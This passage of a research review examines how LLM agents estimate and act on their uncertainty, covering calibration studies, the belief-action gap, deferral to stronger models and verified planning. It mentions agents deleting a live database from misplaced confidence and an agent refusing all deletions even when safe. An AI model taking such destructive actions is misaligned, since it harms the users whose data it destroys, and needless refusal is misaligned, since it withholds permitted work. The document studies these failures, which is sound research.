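Lin and colleagues propose measuring an agent's uncertainty by having it estimate, at every step, the chance that the whole task will succeed, then comparing these estimates with the outcome. They pool these comparisons into a single measure, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error. Because errors in opposite directions can cancel when pooled, they also report early and late steps separately. Finally, they compare the agent's estimates with a baseline that uses only the number of steps so far.

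In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from 2024, answered 300 questions by looking up articles, in at most six steps each. The pooled error across all steps was 0.125, but the estimates were 17 points too low on average at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Recalibrating all the steps together cut the pooled error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. A builder who saw only the pooled figure would think the problem was solved, even though the agent was still far too confident in its longest runs, most of which failed.

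Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly (72% versus 66%), but its pooled error was twice as large, at 0.248. It was overconfident from the first step.

Two smaller models then did simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, with up to 50 steps.

| AUROC | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated chance of success | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Number of steps so far | 0.76 | 0.77 |

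Counting steps works well here because successful runs end early and failing ones continue until the limit. Llama's score of 0.29 is worse than chance, so a monitor that used its estimates would have done worse than one that didn't. Recalibration reduced Llama's calibration error to almost zero, but only by changing every estimate to about 11%, the average success rate across all steps. Estimates that are nearly the same at every step can't help decide when to stop, and the agent that gave every database command a 95% chance of being safe had the same problem.

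These two models are small. On the article questions, Gemini's estimates ranked runs better than the step count did. Whether stated confidence adds anything seems to depend on the task, so a builder has to measure it on the agent's own tasks.

ALFWorld also includes a planner that detects when a step takes the agent further from its goal, which let Lin and colleagues find the first mistake in each run. Each model's average confidence in that mistaken action was about 85%. Only 10% of Qwen's runs with a mistake and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed. Yet both models were underconfident about individual steps on average, so lowering their confidence uniformly would have made calibration worse without identifying the mistakes.

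### Forecasts by coding agents

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models' forecasts of success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that usually span several files. One agent did the work, and a second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work, the second agent could read the code but not run or change it. During the work it saw the run so far, and afterwards it saw the finished change.

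| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

After attempting the tasks, Gemini predicted 77% success but achieved 22%. Some of this gap is due to the tasks being hard, since a model that predicts 75% for every task will look overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. Difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was also overconfident on the article questions, most of which it got right. Kaddour and colleagues also cite Barkan, Black and Sourbut, who found that all the models they tested on coding tasks were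 overconfident.

Estimates made before the work had a slightly higher AUROC than those made after it for all three models, although one would expect seeing the finished change to help. The AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT, 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini, and 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude. None of these differences is statistically significant, so they don't establish that early estimates are better, but there is also no sign that seeing the work helps. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer.

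Drops in confidence during a run were no help in predicting success either. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, including both successful and failed runs, and Claude's fell slightly more in the successful ones. An agent that stopped whenever its confidence dropped would have abandoned runs that were going to succeed.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs first lowered its estimates by up to 15 points. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change that added a field to a list an 85% chance of working. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later function would still drop the field and gave the change a 25% chance, and the change did fail.

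For GPT, though, the estimates fell by 11 points on changes that worked and 12 on changes that didn't, so the request lowered all the numbers about equally. Ordinary recalibration did this much better, with a calibration error of 0.01 instead of 0.30. The other two models lowered their estimates more on failures than on successes, Gemini by 18 points compared with 5 and Claude by 16 compared with 8. That would make the estimates better at telling failures from successes, but with 100 tasks these differences are not significant either. The bug hunt also cost about twice as much, at $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

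Consulting another company's model would have helped little. Before work began, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Different models can evidently share errors, as samples from one model can. When the reviewers looked for bugs, the three models agreed in only 44% of cases, but 38% of their shared verdicts were right.

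### Confident captures in a chess variant

*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested stated confidence in a chess variant with hidden information. Each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and capturing the royal piece wins. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal, and one of them was royal.

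This model is probably an extreme case, since it also had the worst calibration of 15 models on a separate benchmark. Three other models, one of them tested with two limits on output length, were right in 14% to 50% of such captures, but each configuration had only 8 to 24 captures.

Finding the royal piece may also have been impossible. Once the rules no longer determined the answer, none of the predictors Joshi tried reliably beat a uniform guess, not even one with full access to the game's internal state. So the mistake was claiming to know where the royal piece was. A player that spread its probability evenly over the opponent's pieces would have been much better calibrated without knowing any more.

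The captures weren't necessarily bad moves, because taking an ordinary piece is often good chess. In one game, the model gave 70% and 20% to two squares and nothing to a third, then captured on the third for tactical reasons. The royal piece happened to be there, and the model won. Anyone who judged the game by its result alone would have seen no problem. But some systems let an agent act without a person's approval whenever its stated confidence is high enough, and a 50% threshold would have allowed all 62 captures.

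### Results on newer models

Models from the second half of 2026 are more capable, but they are still overconfident. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved math problems from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. They removed problems that had already been solved or weren't clearly stated, which left 87. The model's average estimate for these was 62%, but it solved nine (10%). Estimating 50% for every problem would have given a lower squared error.

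Some of this is a selection effect. The model kept only the problems it rated highly, and any list chosen that way will include many ratings that are too high. The ratings were still informative, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70.

A ranking like this helps a developer who has time to review only a tenth of an agent's commands, because they can review the ones with the lowest confidence. It doesn't justify skipping a check before deleting a database that has no backup, because that requires a reliable confidence estimate of 99.99%.

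More reasoning may not make agents much better at predicting their own performance. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents predicted their own scores on long, specialised tasks and were overconfident on average. The amount of reasoning had almost no effect on the size of the error, but the smallest model was more overconfident than the two larger ones.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 simulated tasks, most of them set around a house. The simulator sometimes made an action fail, or undid an earlier success, without reporting an error. The models forecast the final result more accurately as they worked, but in the later stages they overestimated how much they had already done by 11 to 22 percentage points. One model dropped some bread, saw that its hand was empty and concluded with 88% confidence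 that it had probably finished eating, although the bread was in plain view on the floor. Such mistakes also affected the forecasts, because models became more confident of final success after reporting progress that had not happened.

Correct judgments still received higher confidence than incorrect ones more often than not, with AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.93. Yang and colleagues also recalibrated the estimates using results from other tasks, which reduced the calibration error for every model. For Gemini 3.8 Flash's judgments of whether its last action had changed anything, the error fell to 0.03%. But the model's recalibrated estimates were all in the same narrow band, so they were almost no help in deciding which judgments to double-check.

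## Checking whether uncertainty governs the action

An agent can contain information about a danger without that information affecting what it does. A builder therefore has to distinguish whether the information is decodable, whether the agent uses it, and whether the agent uses it well. Suppose someone had trained a probe that could tell from the July agent's activations whether an address belonged to a live database. The information would then be decodable. The agent would be using it only if changing it changed the action, for example if editing the activations to represent a live address made the agent stop. The agent would be using it well only if it stopped in the right cases. An agent that refuses to delete anything that might be live, even when a tested backup makes the deletion worthwhile, uses the information badly.

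A probe alone cannot show that an agent uses its uncertainty, so four recent studies looked at models' choices. Their results seem at first to conflict.

### Changing confidence and watching the action

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. In the first of four phases, the model had to pick an answer. The researchers took the probability it gave that answer, recalibrated it using other questions, and treated the result as the model's confidence. In the second phase, they added a fifth option to the same questions, declining to answer. Because confidence was measured in the first phase, the option to decline could not have influenced it.

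GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, and its earlier confidence helped predict which ones. Ten extra percentage points of confidence made it about 12 points less likely to decline. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its subject matter, or how easily a search could find relevant text. The model was as likely to answer as to decline at a confidence of about 77%, although nobody had given it a threshold.

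If a right answer is worth 1 point and declining is worth 0, a 77% threshold makes sense when a wrong answer loses about 3.3 points. But the prompt encouraged caution with a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer and the line "It's better to be safe than sorry." The threshold therefore reflects the prompt as well as the model.

A correlation between confidence and declining does not prove that one causes the other. An unfamiliar name in a question, for example, could lower the model's confidence and separately prompt it to decline. In the third phase, the researchers tested for causation by editing the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They selected 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and calculated the average difference in activations between the two groups. Adding this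 difference while the model worked on new questions should raise its confidence, and subtracting the difference should lower it.

Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions when the researchers left it alone, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect passed through each of several intermediate steps. About 67% passed through a shift in confidence from declining to answering, and 26% through a change in how readily the model declined at a given confidence. By this estimate, the edits mainly changed the model's confidence and had less effect on its rule for acting on that confidence.

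This is much better evidence than a correlation, but it is less clear that the edits changed the model's estimate of being right. The researchers had ranked questions by the difference between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining. In the low-confidence group, these probabilities averaged 29% and 27%, so Gemma had come close to declining those questions. The edits may have pushed Gemma towards declining as much as towards being unsure of the answer. The mediation analysis has a similar problem, because its measure of confidence includes the probability of declining, which is very close to the outcome that confidence is supposed to explain.

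Gemma's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions it should answer. Under the strongest push towards low confidence, it answered about a third of the questions and got 59% of those right. Under the strongest push towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 54% of those right. Gemma used whatever the edits changed to decide whether to answer, but declining far more questions raised its accuracy by only about five percentage points.

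In the fourth phase, the prompt told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, and its confidence and the threshold had about equal influence on whether it answered. But it did not follow the instruction exactly. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, yet it declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

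The wording of the instruction mattered a great deal. Gemma rarely declined under the original instruction, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used one under which it always declined at the 100% threshold. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it declined only 4% of questions in the second phase. The models they tested all date from 2024 or 2025 and answered isolated questions without reasoning first. An agent in the middle of a long task has no fifth option for declining and often no reminder to be careful.

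### Sensible decisions based on inflated estimates

The second study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), offered models nine contracts, one after another, to write short Python programs. A model that accepted a contract earned an imaginary $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it didn't. Before each decision, the model stated its chance of success, and it could look back at the results of earlier contracts.

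Half the tasks were ones that all the original models had solved beforehand, and half were ones that all of them had failed. The 512 trials covered every possible order of the two kinds. A model that accepted every contract, or declined every one, would therefore break even on average, while a model that judged its own ability perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract.

Every model predicted that it would succeed more than half the time, even after a run of failures, but its decisions were roughly rational given those estimates. The researchers grouped each model's decisions by how much money it had at the time and looked for a confidence threshold that separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. The thresholds classified nearly all the decisions correctly and were consistent with a decision-maker who wants more money and dislikes risk.

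Suppose a model puts its chance of success at 80% when the real chance is 50%. It expects to gain 60 cents from the contract, so it accepts, and on average it earns nothing. Its belief-action gap is zero, so making it follow its beliefs more closely would not help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its profits by becoming more selective. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half the time, although it was hardly any better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and its profits stayed near zero.

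The finding that the models were "roughly rational" is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers fitted the thresholds and the attitude to risk to decisions the models had already made. A model that accepted 90% of contracts would match a threshold of zero 90% of the time, regardless of its estimates. The format also made it easy for decisions to agree with estimates, because the model wrote its estimate immediately before its decision, on the same line, and the instructions told it to decline any contract it wasn't confident about. Every contract carried a one-dollar gain for success and a one-dollar loss for failure, so the experiment could not show whether a model would require more confidence when failure was more expensive.

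### Acting more without believing more

The estimates were at fault in the contract task, but *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) describes a case where decisions changed even though the estimates hardly did. Twelve frontier models acted as assistants to an analyst whose client wanted to know whether an asset's price would be higher in ten trading days. The models could give a probability, search the web, or decline to answer on the grounds that nobody could know.

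The uncertainty here is aleatoric, since no search can find a price that doesn't exist yet. Aggarwal therefore treats declining as the right choice and counts any answer as a commitment.

| What the model saw | Share of cases in which it committed |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| Two past prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

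Between the first row and the third, the models became roughly eight times as likely to answer, but the average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% grew only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points. The comparison is limited because the prompt asked for a probability only from models that chose to answer. The 4.7 figure therefore comes from about 30 answers, and there are no probabilities for the hundreds of cases where the models didn't answer.

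A further experiment tested whether the panel's contents mattered. On a new set of 24 events, models committed 24.5% of the time with a sparse panel and 37.6% with a full one. The rate was 38.3% when Aggarwal replaced six technical indicators with the same asset's figures from an earlier date, which left nothing visibly wrong, and 36.8% when every number on the panel was false. A full, professional-looking panel raised the commitment rate by about the same amount whether or not its numbers were true.

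The models differed widely around these averages. Claude Sonnet 5 committed in 4% of cases with the sparse panel, 63% with the real one and 71% with the false indicators. Two other Claude models showed the same pattern less strongly. Three models nearly always committed, regardless of the panel, and four never did. A builder who uses one of these models needs the figure for that model, because the average describes hardly any of them.

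The models could recognise unanswerable questions when asked to check. In the original experiment, telling them to decide first whether the question could be answered cut commitment with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%. An equally long instruction to be thorough cut it only to 47.6%. Models that first checked whether a question was answerable judged 90% of the questions unknowable and committed on fewer than 1% of those. The models could also read the panels, since they answered almost all of Aggarwal's questions correctly when the numbers did settle the answer, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value.

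How bad the commitments were is debatable, since a client who hears "52%" has not been badly misled. Counting only answers at least 15 points from 50% lowers the commitment rate with the full panel from 54.0% to 7.5%. The answers were slightly worse than saying 50% every time, with an average squared error of 0.281 instead of 0.250. Aggarwal assigned no value to answering or declining, so nobody can calculate a belief-action gap for these choices.

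The dependence on presentation is more troubling than any single answer. If agents with tools behave the same way, an agent might be more willing to delete a database after printing a page of statistics about it, even if none of them show whether the database is live.

### Splitting a bad choice into two losses

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* offers a way to say how much of a loss comes from bad information and how much from not acting on the information available. Expected regret is the average amount by which an action falls short of the best action in each situation, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each situation is. It divides exactly into two parts:

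expected regret = belief-action gap + value of perfect information

In the earlier example of the July agent that runs the command despite a 10% chance that the address is live, the two parts are 99 and 1.8 points.

The researchers applied this to gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, in a nine-by-nine grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs with probes on its activations, and its preferences by fitting a separate model to its moves to infer which positions it values. They then compared its moves when forced to choose immediately with its moves after reasoning, over 3,194 decisions.

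| Average per decision | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

The gap fell by 43%, but total regret fell by only 15%, because the value of information rose. If we take these figures at face value, reasoning made the agent's moves fit its beliefs better but left those beliefs less precise.

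The value of information may have risen because the probes became worse at reading the model, rather than because the model became less sure. The probes identified the model's exact position in 34.8% of unfamiliar states before reasoning and 13.1% after. The text prompt also showed the whole grid, so the model could be uncertain only about its own reading of it.

The estimate of the model's preferences was weak too. It predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. If the estimated preferences are wrong, even a perfectly consistent agent will appear to have a gap, so part of the fall in the gap could reflect a better estimate. The division itself is sound, but these figures depend on rough measurements of one model in one grid.

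To test when a model settles on a move, the researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose, a method that doesn't need probes. In the median case, the model's preferred move stopped changing 49% of the way through its reasoning. When the model also announced its choice in words, its preference had nearly always settled first, typically about 500 tokens earlier. A doubt that appears late in an agent's reasoning may therefore not affect its action, unless something makes the agent reconsider the decision.

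Changes in the model's preferred move also had little to do with corrected beliefs. The model switched its preferred move 682 times in the cases where the researchers also asked it about its surroundings. Only 14 of those switches came with a change in whether any of its six answers about the current state was correct. In three other cases, the model walked into a wall that it correctly described as blocked when asked. However, the researchers asked these questions separately, so the model may have worked out the answer only because it was asked.

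The text the model had written still strongly influenced its choice. Adding one sentence saying that its second-ranked move was correct changed the choice in every case where the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. Adding a neutral sentence changed the choice in fewer than 10% of cases.

Editing the activations had far less effect. A probe on the last few tokens of reasoning could predict fairly well how settled the model's choice was. But when researchers intervened at that point by adding a direction associated with a particular move, the model made that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than when they added a random direction. They could decode the information but could not use it to control the action. This doesn't show that the model ignores the information, since a different edit might work, as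 one did for Gemma.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as confidence. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and say how confident they were. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Recalibrated token probabilities predicted the choice and the answer's correctness about equally well.

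In the four models that answered without reasoning first, Kumaran also removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but did not predict whether the answer was right (median 0.49). Stated confidence therefore seems to partly reflect how ready the model is to stand by its answer.

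Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence in the contract task may differ from whatever guides its decisions, but reply that stated confidence predicts those decisions well. If the stated number already reflects the model's readiness to accept a contract, it will match the decision whether or not either depends on an estimate of success. The contract results are still good evidence that the stated numbers are too high, but weaker evidence that the model's beliefs govern its choices.

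It may also explain why the market panels changed the models' decisions but not their probabilities. A model's probability that Bitcoin will rise can stay at 52% while the model becomes more confident that it has a predictive edge. In one of Aggarwal's experiments, seven models also rated how much of an edge they had. The average rating rose from 2.0 with no indicators to 14.1 with seven indicators, while commitment rose from 0% to 50%. So the models may have been acting on a false belief about their own predictive ability. That can't be the whole explanation, because in another experiment six models made 89% of their commitments while reporting almost no edge.

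The prompts probably account for more of the disagreement. GPT-4o was warned that it was better to be safe, and the contractors were told to decline when in doubt. Aggarwal left out such hints after finding in trial runs that phrases like "coin flip" suppressed the effect. When he restored the question of knowability, most of the commitments disappeared. This fits the explanation that models can act on their doubts but often don't unless the prompt raises the subject. No single experiment has varied the prompt across all of these tasks, so this explanation is only plausible.

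Prompting has limits, as a test with varying penalties shows. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models that a right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points. The value of λ ranged up to 100. Under the expected-value rule, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least

λ / (1 + λ)

which is 50% when a wrong answer loses 1 point and 99% when it loses 100. The models went on answering nearly everything at every penalty. Their stated confidence did not change with the penalty either, which is as it should be, since a larger fine does not make an answer less likely to be right. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

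In the fourth phase of the experiment on GPT-4o, the model declined to answer more often when the researchers raised the confidence threshold in its instructions. The models in the penalty test barely reacted when the stakes implied a higher threshold, although "Answer only if you are more than 80% confident" and "a wrong answer loses 4 points" call for the same one. Models may be failing to convert stakes into a threshold. The two experiments used different models and questions, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to test by giving the same model both instructions. The conversion matters because people rarely give an agent a threshold. They tell it that a database is important and expect it to work out how sure it has to be.

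### Better estimates or a better link

Builders can also use the penalty test to find out which fault their model has. They can apply the expected-value rule to the model's stated confidence themselves, then compare the result with the model's own choice. Wang, Zhou and colleagues did this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The table gives average scores for penalties of 10 or more, divided by 1 + λ so that large penalties don't dominate the average.

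| Model | Its own decisions | Rule applied to its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The improvement from the first column to the second is how much a model would gain from better linking its uncertainty to its actions. This is nearly all of the loss for GPT-5-nano and about half for Qwen3-Next.

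The second column is still negative for every model, so even with a perfect rule, each would have done better by declining every question, which scores 0. The models were so overconfident that the rule allowed answers it should have blocked. Only better confidence estimates could fix that part of the loss.

The same reasoning sorts the other failures, though with less precision.

| Failure | Main remedy |
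|---|---|
| Accepting contracts it cannot fulfil, at a stated 80% | Better estimates, since the choice already fits the stated confidence |
| Answering despite a penalty that its own confidence doesn't justify | A better link, then better estimates |
| Answering an unknowable question because the panel looks authoritative | A better link, since the model can judge the question unknowable and no search can settle it |
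| Walking into a wall it can describe | A better link, if it had the information when it chose |
| Choosing the best move for a mistaken idea of its position | Better information |

A builder should be careful about strengthening the link between an agent's beliefs and its actions before correcting its overconfidence. Suppose the overconfident agent from the earlier database example checks every database anyway, because its training made checking a habit. It has a small belief-action gap, since by its own estimate the check isn't worth making. Strengthening the link would close this gap by making the agent stop checking. The agent would then do far worse, even though every measure of consistency between its beliefs and actions would improve.

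## Making an agent act on its uncertainty

A builder can tie an agent's actions more closely to its uncertainty by adding an outside program that allows or blocks proposed actions based on that uncertainty, or by training the model to choose differently. An outside program is easier to inspect, and the model's reasoning can't override it the way Claude Mythos 5's reasoning overrode a correct doubt. But the program helps only if the uncertainty estimate is informative and the cautious action is better than the original one.

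### Choosing a threshold from costs

The simplest program estimates how uncertain the model is about a proposed action. If the estimate is below a threshold, the program runs the action. Otherwise, it substitutes a cautious one.

The estimate is often a raw score, such as the average log-probability of the tokens in a command, but a builder can still find a sensible threshold by testing several on logged steps with known outcomes. In a hypothetical example, an agent has taken 1,000 steps, 100 of them mistaken. The builder ranks the steps by uncertainty and considers handing the most uncertain ones to a person, who always gets them right. Each step handed over subtracts 1 point for the person's time.

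| Steps handed over | Mistakes caught | Total cost if a mistake loses 1 | If it loses 5 | If it loses 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | **100** | 500 | 5,000 |
| 50 | 25 | 125 | 425 | 3,800 |
| 150 | 50 | 200 | **400** | 2,650 |
| 400 | 85 | 415 | 475 | 1,150 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | **1,000** |

At the best threshold, the agent hands over no steps when mistakes do little harm and every step when they do great harm. Between these extremes, the builder should keep lowering the threshold as long as handing over the extra steps saves more points than it loses. Going from 50 steps to 150 adds 100 steps, of which 25 are mistakes. If a mistake loses 5 points, handing over each of these steps saves 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 points on average, more than the 1 point lost by handing it over. Going from 150 to 400 saves only 0.7 points per added step, which is less than that 1 point.

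If the replacement also makes mistakes, the builder has to subtract its error rate from the agent's. Suppose a stronger model gets 10% of those 100 steps wrong, and using it also loses 1 point per step. Handing the steps over then saves only 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 points each, which is less than the 1 point lost, so it is no longer worthwhile.

Because some mistakes do more harm than others, a database agent needs at least two confidence thresholds, one for steps it can undo and a much stricter one for deletions.

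### Deferring to a stronger model

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) passes a step to a larger model when a small, cheap model's uncertainty about its action is high. The small model first reasons about the situation and then writes an action. ReDAct calculates how improbable the action's tokens were on average, a measure related to perplexity. If the result is above a set threshold, the larger model reasons from scratch, and the agent takes that model's action without further checks.

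They scored the action instead of the reasoning because action scores better distinguished right steps from wrong ones. On 2,411 steps labelled by GPT-5.2, the measure had an AUROC of 0.68 for actions and 0.62 for reasoning.

On 400 household tasks in ALFWorld, the small model Qwen3-80B succeeded 68.3% of the time alone and 80.8% when it could defer to GPT-5.2, which succeeded 78.3% of the time alone. When deferral was allowed, GPT-5.2 handled only about 15% of the steps, so the test cost $16.25, compared with $9.22 for the small model alone and about $45 for GPT-5.2 alone. On MiniGrid, a set of grid puzzles, deferring raised success from 85.5% to 95.0%, compared with 99.0% for GPT-5.2 alone.

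Most of this gain came from having the larger model take some of the steps, not from detecting uncertainty. When Piatrashyn and colleagues deferred steps to the larger model at random, with the same target number of calls, success rose to 77.0% on ALFWorld and 93.0% on MiniGrid. Using the uncertainty score to choose which steps to defer added another 2 to 4 points.

Deferrals on ALFWorld also tended to come late, after the small model had already got into trouble. That is acceptable when the model has put a mug in the wrong cupboard, but it would be too late after a deletion. The researchers set the threshold to produce about five calls to the larger model per task, regardless of how serious a mistake would be.

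### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the action

A stronger model may be better at choosing a command, but it can't determine from an ambiguous request which of two tables a developer wanted to delete. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore has the agent report two numbers at each step. Request uncertainty runs from 0, when the request is fully specified, to 1, when critical details are missing. Action confidence is the agent's estimate that its chosen action will help, given its current understanding of the request. The agent reports its request uncertainty before choosing an action, and if the number is 0.5 or more, it must ask for clarification.

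To test this, Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. One ALFWorld request became "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version and continued. Five models tried 100 tasks in each condition.

Matsnev scored the agent's questions with F1, which combines the share that were needed with the share of incomplete requests the agent asked about. The average F1 was 0.68 on ALFWorld and 0.46 on WebShop, compared with 0.39 and 0.18 for agents that reported a single confidence number.

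These gains are less impressive than they look. Because half the requests were incomplete, an agent that asked about every task would score 0.67, about the same as the new method on ALFWorld and much higher than the new method on WebShop. On WebShop, the agents decided correctly whether to ask only 49% of the time on average. Some models did better; on ALFWorld, for example, 94% of GPT-5.1's questions were needed, though it asked about only 48% of the incomplete requests.

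Reporting the extra number may also make agents worse at their tasks. Across all the benchmarks and models, average success was 28.6% with a single confidence number and 27.0% with the two-number method. With roughly 2,500 runs per method, that difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.1's success rate fell much more on a set of simulated websites, from 32.1% to 19.2%, but did not drop on the standard ALFWorld tasks. Matsnev found that agents that failed only with the two-number method often spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on what to do.

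### Committing only to verified facts

Qu (2026), in *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning*, allows an agent to use guesses while planning but not as grounds for acting. The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent proposes several plans and lists the facts that each one requires.
2. For each unknown fact, a predictor estimates whether it is true and how uncertain that estimate is.
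3. If the estimate is close to 50% or very uncertain, the agent checks the fact. Otherwise it records the estimate as a guess and drops any plans that conflict with it.
4. The agent carries out the best remaining plan only if it has observed every required fact or can deduce it from what it has observed.

A wrong guess can make the agent discard a good plan, but it can't make a bad plan pass the final test. Qu proves that, if the final test is sound, the chance that an approved plan is feasible is at least 1 minus the sum of the checks' error rates. With five checks that are each wrong 1% of the time, that chance is at least 95%, however bad the guesses are.

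Under this procedure, the July agent would have had to check whether the address belonged to a disposable database instead of relying on a confident guess, provided that this fact was on its list. But a language model writes the list, and a model that doesn't know that Prisma empties the shadow database has no reason to include that fact. "Feasible" also means only that the plan can run and reach its stated goal. The July command met that standard, so the goal would have had to include keeping the data.

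Another gap in the published procedure is that the agent stops treating a fact as something to check once it has recorded a guess about it. If the best remaining plan depends on that guess, the plan fails the final test and the agent has to start planning again. A builder could avoid this by adding a round of checks on guessed facts just before the final test.

On 134 ALFWorld tasks, the method succeeded 98.7% of the time and its best rival 98.3%, a difference of less than one task. On unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, it scored 58.6 and the best rival 54.8. When Qu removed the final test, failures on ALFWorld rose from 2% to 9%. Removing only the rule for choosing what to check raised them to 4%. Requiring verified facts therefore seems to matter more than choosing carefully what to check.

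The checks use up some of the agent's 50 steps, and some checks change the environment, for example by opening a container. The success rate was 88% at first and reached about 98% only after three or four rounds of learning from failure. A company is unlikely to let an agent practice this way on its live database.

### A world model the agent can question

Most world models built for agents predict the future, such as what will happen if the agent opens a drawer. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) adds queries about the present. In its version of ALFWorld, the agent can query an object's location and receive a list of possible places, ranked by probability. If a mug could be in any of ten places, each starts at 10%. After the agent searches four of them without finding it, each of the other six rises to about 17%.

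They tested this on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and BabyAI, a grid world where the agent sees only what is in front of it. Each agent used one of three models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Combining questions about the present with a tool that warned of invalid actions helped in every case. Sonnet gained little on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, which it had already nearly mastered, but a lot on BabyAI.

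To test whether the gain came only from a better record of what the agent had seen, Kumar and colleagues gave some agents that record without the list of places where an unseen object might be. These agents did worse than agents that also had the list. In another test, some places were much more likely than others to hold the object. Agents that saw the list without probabilities solved about as many tasks in the end as agents that saw the probabilities, but they needed more steps.

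However, the researchers wrote the world models by hand, using their knowledge of where each game can place objects. In one task, Sonnet had to heat an egg that the game had put in the garbage can. Without the list, it ran out of actions while searching places where this game never puts eggs. The list represented uncertainty, but it also gave the agent facts about the game that weren't in the record. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from representing uncertainty and how much came from those facts, or whether a world model learned from experience would help as much.

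The main results also count only actions in the environment, not queries to the world model. Nothing makes an agent query the model. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Qian and colleagues in which agents with a perfect simulator often failed to use it when it would have helped.

### When a good warning makes things worse

Even an accurate warning can do harm if the agent responds badly to it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic to predict whether a run would fail. The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the program either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a warning.

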